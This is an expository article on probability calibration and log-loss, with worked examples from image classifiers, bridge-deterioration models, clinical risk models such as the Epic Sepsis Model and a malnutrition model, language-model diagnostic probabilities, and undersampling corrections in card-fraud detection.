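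Log-loss can rise even as errors fall, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the growing confidence of a network that already classifies almost all its training cases correctly. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. If it is wrong in 29% of cases, its log-loss is 0.74. If further training changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01 and reduces the errors to 27%, the log-loss rises to 1.25.

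They also found that wider and deeper networks tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a form of regularisation, kept improving calibration well past the point of highest accuracy. They did not claim to have established the causes. The networks and training methods they studied date from the mid-2010s.

Later work supports the general mechanism. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) tracked the components of log-loss during training. As the network overfitted, validation log-loss rose only because calibration error rose, while refinement error stayed fairly flat and accuracy constant. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), networks trained with Muon, a recent optimisation method, had almost no expected calibration error on their training data but were severely overconfident on test data.

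The same divergence appears in language models, where log-loss measures how well a model predicts text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models for many epochs on a limited amount of text and found that validation log-loss could rise without benchmark accuracy falling. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives, even if all of these probabilities are poor. In another experiment, training on medium-quality text led to the lowest validation log-loss, but training on high-quality text led to better benchmark results. Ni and colleagues attribute such mismatches to overconfidence. This evidence is less direct than that from image classifiers, because the log-loss and the accuracy come from different tasks. The validation text also came from a different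 collection than the training text, which could have affected the comparison of text qualities.

*Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) recommends monitoring log-loss after temperature scaling, as in the epoch-selection procedure described earlier. It found that temperature scaling, averaging several models and averaging a model's weights over training can each reverse which version looks best. Monitoring accuracy is less reliable. When Berta and colleagues chose the training epoch by accuracy on large tabular datasets, log-loss was often poor even after temperature scaling.

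A rise in log-loss of this kind can still harm decisions, even if accuracy improves. If overconfidence doubles the log-odds of every prediction, a patient with a 15% risk is given a predicted risk of 3%. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not change, but the patient falls below a treatment threshold of 10%.

### Equal accuracy with very different log-loss

A study of bridge inspections shows how much accuracy can miss. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (Yasuno, Kobayashi and Sakaguchi, 2026) predicts the condition of ten types of bridge component at the next inspection from the component's age, the bridge's length and area, and the amount of traffic. It compares four ways of rescaling these inputs before fitting the model and selects among them by accuracy and fitting time. For each type of component, it keeps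 a method unless another is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one.

One method, the Box–Cox transformation, reshapes each input with a power function. It produced a usable model for only four of the ten components, but the selection rule chose it for three:

| Component | Test cases | Box–Cox accuracy | Box–Cox log-loss | Log-loss of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
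| Bearing | 1,995 | 0.483 | 14.26 | 1.98 to 2.05 |
| Cross girder | 275 | 0.396 | 16.64 | 2.97 to 3.44 |
| Slope protection | 38 | 0.474 | 13.85 | about 1.28 |

The methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.03 for each component and were equal for slope protection. Their log-losses differed by a factor of about 5 to 11 according to these figures, although the study's text gives 7 to 13.

These log-losses are so high because the Box–Cox models gave their predictions probabilities close to 1 and were wrong about half the time. Yasuno and colleagues clipped probabilities at 10^(−12), which limits the penalty for one case to 27.6. Multiplying this maximum penalty by the share of wrong predictions gives 14.28 for bearings and 16.68 for cross girders, almost exactly the reported values. In nearly every wrong prediction, the model must therefore have given the actual condition a probability close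 to or below 10^(−12). Clipping at 10^(−6) instead would roughly halve the Box–Cox log-losses, but they would still be much higher than the others.

The other methods were not necessarily good. If there were five possible conditions, giving each a probability of 20% would have a log-loss of 1.61, which is better than any of the four methods achieved for bearings or cross girders. Comparing each method with a simple baseline, and not only with the other methods, would have revealed this.

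An engineer who acts only on the most likely condition would make about as many errors with any of the methods. The choice of method matters more to an engineer who closes or repairs a component when its probability of serious deterioration exceeds, say, 5%, because the Box–Cox models would often give near-zero probabilities to components that then deteriorated. Yasuno and colleagues recommend accepting a faster method only if its log-loss is not materially worse. They also warn that they used the test data to select the methods, so the selected models' accuracies are optimistic.

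### Judging an improvement in log-loss

Someone comparing an old and a new version of a model can use the following procedure on cases that neither version has seen:

1. Calculate a paired confidence interval for the difference in log-loss.
2. Split the difference into calibration error and refinement error.
3. Count the decisions that change at each plausible threshold, separately for positive and negative cases.
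4. Calculate the change in cost at each of those thresholds.

The improvement in log-loss is the average, across cases, of the old penalty minus the new one. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, the improvement is 0.144, with a paired 95% interval from 0.100 to 0.189. If a few large penalties dominate, repeatedly resampling the cases gives a more reliable interval. If a patient contributes several cases, the analyst should resample patients instead.

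Separate intervals for the two versions can be misleading. ADNEX's total log-loss had an interval of 334 to 407 before recalibration and 307 to 368 afterwards. The intervals overlap, but much of their width comes from differences between the women, which affect both versions. Recalibration fitted only two quantities and lowered the total by 33. Under the standard likelihood-ratio test, the probability of so large a fall would be far below one in a billion if the original predictions had already been calibrated.

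Recalibrating both versions with the same method, fitted on separate data, splits the improvement in log-loss into two components. The difference between the recalibrated log-losses estimates the change in refinement error, and the rest of the improvement is the change in calibration error. For ADNEX, the whole improvement came from lower calibration error, and a gain of this kind doesn't require a new model. A reduction in refinement error means the new version separates cases that the old one could not, and no change of threshold on the old version can fully reproduce it.

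*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* recommends evaluating a range of thresholds, which for ovarian surgery is 5% to 40%. At each threshold, the analyst should count the patients who cross in each direction, not just the total flagged. If 50 patients move above the threshold and 50 move below it, the total stays the same although 100 patients receive different treatment.

The saving from a new version is the cost of the errors it avoids minus the cost of the errors it introduces. For ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, recalibration saved 12 units. A rough 95% interval, based on the outcomes of the 118 women whose predicted risk crossed the threshold, runs from a loss of 55 to a saving of 79. The data therefore show that recalibration improved the probabilities, but not that it improved decisions at this threshold.

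Statisticians disagree about whether to use such intervals for decisions. Van Calster and colleagues report them for net benefit but note that basing decisions on them contradicts decision analysis, under which a hospital should choose the option with the best expected result even if the difference is uncertain. On that view, the hospital should use the recalibrated probabilities. The wide interval is still useful for deciding whether to collect more data, particularly on women with original predictions between 4% and 10%.

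## Predicted probabilities in medical decisions

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know how high the patient's risk is, whereas a fraud team that reviews the 100 highest-scoring payments a day needs only a ranking. Suppose the statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. It then prevents five events among 100 patients with a ten-year risk of 20%, and one among 100 patients with a risk of 4%. Side effects are about as common in both groups, so the drug may be worth taking at 20% but not at 4%.

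Patients also differ in how high their risk must be before they want a drug. Someone who dislikes taking tablets may want it only at a risk above 20%, while someone whose father died of a heart attack may want it above 5%. If both have a risk of 12% and a model predicts 24%, the reluctant patient takes a drug she would have declined, and the other patient's decision does not change. A hospital can't correct this by tuning one threshold to its own outcomes, because each patient compares the predicted risk with their own threshold.

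According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026), heart surgeons quote the predicted risk of death to patients and families when asking for consent, and the prediction influences whether a borderline candidate gets surgery, a catheter procedure or drugs. Health systems also use predicted deaths to compare hospitals whose patients differ in how ill they are. The paper describes a comparison on more than 220,000 adults in which machine learning had an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk score, but was no better calibrated.

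### Overtreatment and undertreatment

Overestimating risk leads to overtreatment, and underestimating it leads to undertreatment. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which researchers had tested on 2 million patients:

| | QRISK2-2011 | NICE Framingham |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| Calibration | good | risk too high |
| Men aged 35 to 74 above a 20% threshold, per 1,000 | 110 | 206 |

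NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2, but it would have put almost twice as many men above the 20% risk threshold that was traditional at the time. Of the 206 men it would have put above the threshold, at least 96 had a QRISK2 prediction below 20%. Since QRISK2 was well calibrated, the average risk of those men was probably below 20% too. A health service that chose the model with the higher AUC would have overtreated more men.

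Miscalibration can do harm even where no threshold exists. In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, a model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation (IVF) gives couples false hope. Couples with good prospects of conceiving without treatment may also have IVF unnecessarily, which puts the woman at risk of side effects such as overstimulated ovaries.

### Why calibration may not transfer between hospitals

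A given disease is often more common among patients at university hospitals than at regional hospitals, so a model from a university hospital may overestimate risk elsewhere. The base-rate correction fixes this if only the base rate differs, but other things usually differ too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease.

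The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, although the base rates alone would lead one to expect underestimation. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. The base-rate correction would have multiplied the odds of every prediction by 1.75 and made the overestimation worse. The Innsbruck patients' recorded characteristics had evidently raised the predictions more than they raised the actual frequency of disease. Re-estimating the model's weights on the local data improved its calibration.

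Differences in measurement have a similar effect. Laboratories use different test kits, and two doctors may read the same ultrasound image differently. Suppose each unit of a blood marker adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds, and one hospital's equipment reads a unit too high. A patient whose predicted probability should be 10% then gets 15%.

Hospitals and researchers may also count different events under the same name. A transplanted kidney that does not work properly at first has delayed graft function. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (Gogna, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 reports on predicting it in populations not restricted to children. Of these, 100 defined it as dialysis within seven days, 32 used another definition and 10 gave none. If 30 of 100 patients meet a broad definition and only 20 meet a narrow one, a prediction of 30% is right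 for the broad definition but too high for the narrow one.

Good calibration across a whole hospital can hide errors in a particular group. Gogna and colleagues report that a widely tested 2010 model of delayed graft function was adequately calibrated overall in a group of Chinese patients. But for kidneys from donors aged five or younger, it predicted a frequency of 9%, while the observed frequency was 27%.

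Calibration can also deteriorate within one hospital. European IVF clinics have moved towards transferring fewer embryos per cycle and, because freezing techniques have improved, storing more for later, which changes the success rate a model should predict. Heart surgery results have improved since researchers developed the established risk scores, so Magouliotis and colleagues warn that these scores tend to overestimate the risk of today's low-risk patients. Yet EuroSCORE II substantially underestimates deaths after surgery for a tear in the wall of the aorta. A hospital that lowered all its predictions to match the overall death rate would make that error larger.

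### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis. Version 2, released in 2022, uses boosted decision trees, calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients.

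In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that identified 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
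|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital therefore cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold. Michigan would identify fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

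The supplement to Wong and colleagues' article has a calibration plot for each site, but the article gives no calibration intercept or slope. The precision figures alone show that staff should not read the score as a percentage. If a score of 37 meant a 37% chance of sepsis during the stay, at least 37% of the Emory patients who reached it should have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. At MetroHealth, 20% of those who reached 35 developed sepsis. The mismatch was smaller in Oregon, and in Michigan the score and the percentage who developed sepsis almost agree.

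Thresholds could range from 14 to 37 even if the same score meant the same risk at every hospital. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at two hospitals. Most sepsis patients have obvious signs and predictions around 40% at the first, but vague signs and predictions around 15% at the second. Identifying 60% of cases then requires a much lower threshold at the second hospital. Michigan's lower AUC fits this explanation, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in the complex patients of large referral hospitals. The tuning at each site may also have changed what the scores mean. Separating these explanations requires comparing how often sepsis followed the same score at each hospital, which calibration plots show.

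A probability of sepsis also needs a time window. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated an untuned copy of version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area:

| | One score per hospitalisation | Repeated scores, sepsis within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
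| Precision at a score of 25 or more | 14.5% | 4% |

For the left-hand column, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never had it. This favours the model because it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. The right-hand column is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives an alert and has to decide what to do in the next few hours. A recalibrated score could match either of these frequencies, but not both. Tuttle and colleagues write that the score is not an absolute probability.

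Wong and colleagues found a similar burden of false alarms. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Version 1 was considerably worse. At the same four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision at 60% sensitivity from 7% to 14%. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three earlier studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Its predictions were less accurate at hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with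 several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that calibration was also poor in a validation on 38,455 hospitalisations.

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have been part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to help. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, and 95 were using version 2.

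Two studies of version 1 at the University of Michigan also show how the base rate affects the precision of alerts. Both used a threshold of 6, and their AUCs were similar (0.63 and 0.62). Precision was 12% in the first study, where 6.6% of patients had sepsis, and 8% in the second, where 4.9% did. At the first study's recall and specificity, the lower base rate alone would have reduced precision from 12% to 9%.

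### Recalibrating a malnutrition model

Since 2020, five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York have used a model called MUST-Plus to predict each day which inpatients are malnourished. Dietitians use the predictions to decide whom to see first. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions with the dietitians' diagnoses. They recalibrated the model on 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022, then tested it on 17,278 patients from 2023, of whom 23% were malnourished.

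The original model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its predictions were far too high. It had a calibration intercept of −1.17 and a slope of 1.37, which means that a prediction of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 24%. The error also differed between groups:

| | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Actual risk at a prediction of 50% | Actual risk at a prediction of 80% |
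|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −1.49 | 1.42 | 18% | 62% |
| Men | −0.88 | 1.40 | 29% | 74% |
| Black patients | −1.07 | 1.43 | 26% | 71% |
| White patients | −1.17 | 1.29 | 24% | 65% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published intercepts and slopes. A woman and a man with the same prediction had quite different risks. The differences between Black and White patients were smaller, and the model discriminated about equally well in both groups, so comparing AUCs would not have revealed them.

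Recalibration with an intercept and a slope, as in Platt scaling, reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 19 percentage points to 1. Correcting only the intercept left a gap of 4 points. Most of the difference between women and men also disappeared. But sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.35, while specificity rose from 0.74 to 0.93. In 10,000 patients with a malnutrition rate of 23%, that would mean:

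| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Malnourished patients flagged | 1,725 | 805 |
| Malnourished patients missed | 575 | 1,495 |
| Other patients flagged | 2,002 | 539 |

Sensitivity probably fell because the thresholds stayed the same after recalibration. Each hospital flagged patients above a threshold between 44% and 58%, which it had chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity on the original predictions. Recalibration lowered predictions of 44% and 58% to roughly 18% and 33%, so the old thresholds now flagged only patients with a much higher actual risk than before. Liou and colleagues expect that lower thresholds would restore sensitivity, but did not test this. This kind of recalibration preserves the ranking of patients, so thresholds of about 18% to 33% should flag nearly the same patients as the original thresholds did before recalibration.

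Whether the hospitals should restore the old decisions depends on the relative harm of missed cases and unnecessary flags. In the table, recalibration leads to 920 more missed cases of malnutrition and 1,463 fewer unnecessary flags, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case does less than 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary flag. A missed case probably does more harm than that, because untreated malnutrition can lead to complications and readmission, while a visit from a dietitian costs little. The effect on women deserves particular attention because sensitivity among them fell to 0.27.

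Two features of the study make the size of the original error uncertain. Liou and colleagues used the highest prediction from each patient's stay, which will tend to be too high even if the daily predictions are calibrated. They also included only patients whom dietitians had assessed, and the dietitians had used the model to help choose these patients.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Doctors act on predictions, and their actions change the outcomes that researchers later use to check the model. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a heart attack if untreated. Their doctors prescribe a drug that halves the risk, and 150 of the patients have a heart attack. The model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If an analyst recalibrates it to 15% and the treatment threshold is 20%, doctors will stop treating such patients, whose risk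 will then return to 30%.

The opposite case is more dangerous, because the model may appear to improve as patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted chance of survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited most.

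An invented example shows the effect on the usual measures. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and another 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The model learned from patients who all had radiotherapy, so it predicts a 70% chance of survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

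| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Log-loss | 0.642 | 0.601 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet both AUC and log-loss improve. A calibration plot would show the change, because only 20% of the patients with a 40% predicted chance of survival survive. If an analyst then recalibrated the model, calibration would be perfect and log-loss would fall further, to 0.556, but the hospital would continue to withhold the treatment.

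*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which doctors do not offer a machine that takes over the work of the lungs to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. These patients might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Advances in the technology could make the machine worthwhile for them, but the data would never show this because none of them would receive it.

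Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both, in a simple setting with one binary patient characteristic where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. What a change in AUC means in this setting depends on the previous policy. If doctors had treated no one and now treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means that the change helped patients and a rise means that it harmed them. If doctors had treated everyone and now treat only high-risk patients, the reverse is true. In simulations, harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

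Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that using a model has not changed any group's outcomes if the model is calibrated both before and after deployment. If 10% of the patients with a prediction of 10% fall ill before doctors use the model, and 10% still do afterwards, using it has not prevented any illness in that group. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. If doctors use it to stop a treatment that does not work, outcomes and calibration stay the same, but the patients avoid the side effects.

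The problem may also affect the sepsis results. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a body fluid culture, and an alert may prompt those orders. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1 and the rate of sepsis did not change after they introduced version 2. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by studying the model while it ran without showing scores to staff.

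A silent trial shows whether the probabilities are right under existing care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether using them helps patients by giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. They also recommend models that predict the outcome with and without treatment. These models require data from randomised trials or records that include every important reason for treating one patient and not another.

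### How often studies report calibration

Many medical studies do not check calibration. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models already available to hospitals, doctors or patients. Researchers had assessed calibration for 32% of them during development and updated 13% after introducing them. Studies of the models' effects generally found better care, but Saelmans and colleagues judged 86% of the publications to be at high risk of bias.

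The share of studies that assess calibration varies widely across reviews of particular diseases. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found an assessment of calibration in only 12 of 169 studies. This count is lenient because it includes studies that reported a Brier score, which mixes calibration with refinement. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (2026), a review on age-related muscle loss, found an assessment in 10 of 28 studies. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), which covers sepsis in intensive care, 38 of 75 studies reported calibration, while an AUC was available for 64.

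Independent tests of existing models also often omit calibration. According to Gogna and colleagues, fourteen groups of researchers tested the 2010 model of delayed graft function on new patients, but only five assessed its calibration. Patel and colleagues could not pool calibration results for Epic's models because most of the studies did not report any.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, whether built with regression or machine learning. The list covers how they evaluated performance (for example, discrimination, calibration and clinical utility) and the results with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. It also covers any recalibration and any differences in performance between hospitals. The guideline sets no minimum level of calibration.

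Few studies closely follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. None of the 28 studies of muscle loss met every applicable item, and the best met 42 of 50. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that studies using machine learning met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. Studies using traditional statistics met 38% of the items in the older TRIPOD guideline, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

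### Diagnostic probabilities from language models

Doctors and patients can now ask a general-purpose language model for a diagnosis and a probability. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (2026) tested two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3, on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Each model gave 200 responses, choosing among four classes.

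| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error of the top choice | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| Brier score of the top choice | 0.104 | 0.109 |

Gemini's probabilities were much better calibrated, but the Brier scores were almost equal, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. A lower refinement error must therefore have offset Claude's larger calibration error. The calibration term of the Brier score is at least the square of the expected calibration error, so it is at least 0.063 for Claude. If that estimate is accurate, ideal recalibration would lower Claude's Brier score to about 0.04 or less, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only 200 responses. Claude was probably underconfident, because overconfidence of 25 percentage points would normally produce a much worse Brier score.

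Language models can also overestimate risk. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (2026), GPT and Gemini models predicted which students would screen positive. Their AUCs on the test data were 0.82 and 0.83, close to the 0.85 of an XGBoost model trained on the questionnaires. But their calibration intercepts were −0.95 and −1.21, which means they overestimated the risk considerably, whereas XGBoost had an intercept of 0.25.

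Recalibration can improve a model's Brier score without improving the decisions based on its probabilities. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested language models on sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia, and found that most of their raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Recalibration brought their Brier scores to about the level of the best conventional models. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, however, Platt scaling made the average net benefit lower than it was without recalibration, because it squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range. Beta calibration gave the best overall results.

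## Predicted probabilities in fraud detection

Fraud is far rarer than the diseases discussed above, so even a useless model can have a log-loss close to zero. Researchers often test fraud models on a public set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the collection of 21.8 million online payments from which this set was taken. Only the time and amount of each payment are readable (Musayev, 2026, *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*). The other 28 inputs are mathematical combinations of the original data, used to protect customers' privacy.

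A model that gives every payment in this dataset the base rate has a log-loss of

−0.00173 ln 0.00173 − 0.99827 ln 0.99827 = 0.0127

A log-loss of 0.0127 is therefore no evidence that a model can detect fraud. Suppose a better model gives 500 payments a fraud probability of 80%, and 400 of them are frauds. It gives the other 284,307 payments, which include the remaining 92 frauds, a probability of 0.032%. Its log-loss is 0.0038. This is only 0.009 lower than the base-rate model's log-loss, but it is a 70% reduction, and the better model has put four-fifths of the frauds into a group of 500 payments.

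### Undersampling and its correction

Some models tend to miss fraud when it is very rare, and training on millions of genuine payments takes time. Developers therefore often use undersampling, which keeps all the frauds and discards most of the genuine payments. Balancing the card dataset 1 to 1 leaves 492 frauds and 492 of the 284,315 genuine payments. The base rate of fraud in the training data is then 50%, so the model's predicted probabilities are far too high for real payments.

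Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied this distortion and how to correct it. If β is the share of genuine payments kept and pₛ is the probability from the model trained on the reduced data, the corrected probability is

p = βpₛ / (βpₛ − pₛ + 1)

This is the base-rate correction from the calibration section, which here multiplies the odds by β. For the balanced card dataset, β is 492/284,315, or 0.00173. A reported probability of 95% is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying by β gives odds of 0.033, or a probability of 3.2%.

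| Reported after 1-to-1 balancing | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 14.6% |
| 99.9% | 63.4% |

A payment is more likely to be fraudulent than genuine only if the model reports more than 99.83%.

Without the correction, the better model described above would output 99.96% instead of 80%, and 15.8% instead of 0.032%. Its probabilities would add up to about 45,300 frauds, when there were 492. The log-loss would rise from 0.0038 to 0.174, almost 14 times that of the base-rate model, and a rule that flags payments with a predicted probability above 10% would flag all 284,807. AUC would not change, because the correction preserves the order of the payments, so a developer who checks only AUC would miss the error.

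Undersampling can still affect the ranking because the model learns from different data. In *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) analyse two opposing effects. Training on fewer cases makes the estimates noisier, but balancing moves low probabilities further apart, so noise is less likely to reverse their order. In the balanced card dataset, true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% become 37% and 54%. High probabilities move closer together, with 50% and 60% becoming 99.8% and 99.9%. The gaps widen below a true probability of about 4% and shrink above it.

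In one simulation, 5% of cases were positive and the researchers trained each model on 1,000 cases. Balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 among the 89% of test cases for which the theory predicted an improvement. Among the rest, it rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers assume that estimation errors have the same average size at every probability, and they conclude that the overall effect is hard to predict for a real dataset. A fraud team that reviews only the riskiest payments has less to gain from balancing, since most of the benefit is at low probabilities.

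### Platt scaling after undersampling

The correction formula needs no outcome data beyond the share of payments kept, but it assumes that the model was calibrated on its balanced training data and does not correct any other error. Developers can instead fit a recalibration method to held-out payments with the original base rate, and many choose Platt scaling.

In *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) warn against using Platt scaling after undersampling without checking whether it suits the model. The correction for undersampling adds a constant, ln β, to the log-odds. For the balanced card dataset, this constant is −6.36. Platt scaling as described earlier can learn this correction exactly, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −6.36, because it first converts each prediction to log-odds. Many studies skip the conversion and fit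 the regression to the raw probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford prove in the paper's 2024 preprint that this version cannot correct even a model that is perfect on its undersampled data.

In the card dataset, a regression on raw probabilities that gives the right answer for reported values of 50% and 99% would turn a reported 99.9% into 16%, when the correct value is 63%. Because 99% and 99.9% are so close on the probability scale, a straight line on that scale barely separates them, although their odds differ by a factor of ten. The worst errors can therefore affect the payments most likely to be fraudulent.

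Phelps and colleagues also prove that Platt scaling works on raw probabilities, without conversion to log-odds, if the model pulls its probabilities towards 50% in a particular S-shaped pattern, and that it still works after undersampling. When Platt scaling would not have calibrated the same model trained on all the data, they recommend converting to log-odds and fitting a logistic generalised additive model, a regression that can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Fitting a curve requires more data than estimating a single constant, but the recalibration model has only one input, so it is quick to fit even on millions of payments.

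### How resampling affects calibration and F1

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared several ways of balancing training data, including SMOTE, a form of oversampling that creates synthetic positive cases between real ones with similar inputs. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public datasets, with ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. The datasets covered diabetes, credit risk, speech sounds, income and yeast genes, but not card fraud.

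| Training data | Expected calibration error | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Undersampled | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling improved F1 but more than tripled the calibration error, so anyone who selected a method by F1 would have chosen the one with the worst probabilities. Both results occurred because undersampling raises the predicted probabilities. More cases then exceed 0.5, which can increase F1 in the same way as lowering the threshold on the original model. In the balanced card dataset, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true fraud probability of 0.17%.

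The yeast dataset accounts for much of the average increase. It had 34 positive cases among 2,417, so undersampling left only about 50 cases for training, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Without this dataset, the average rises from 0.063 to 0.134. Liu attributes the extreme result mainly to the small training set, because another balanced sample of the same size gave an error of 0.397. But both samples were half positive, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of size and base rate. A model that learned nothing from balanced data except the base rate would predict 50% for every case, which would give an error of 0.486 on this dataset. The changed base rate could therefore explain most of the increase in error.

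Applying the analytic correction to the undersampled models would have helped to settle this, but Liu tested it only on SMOTE, where it did not improve calibration. For gradient boosting, the correction changed the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, a difference well within chance, and on the income data it raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression on held-out data reduced the average calibration error to 0.026.

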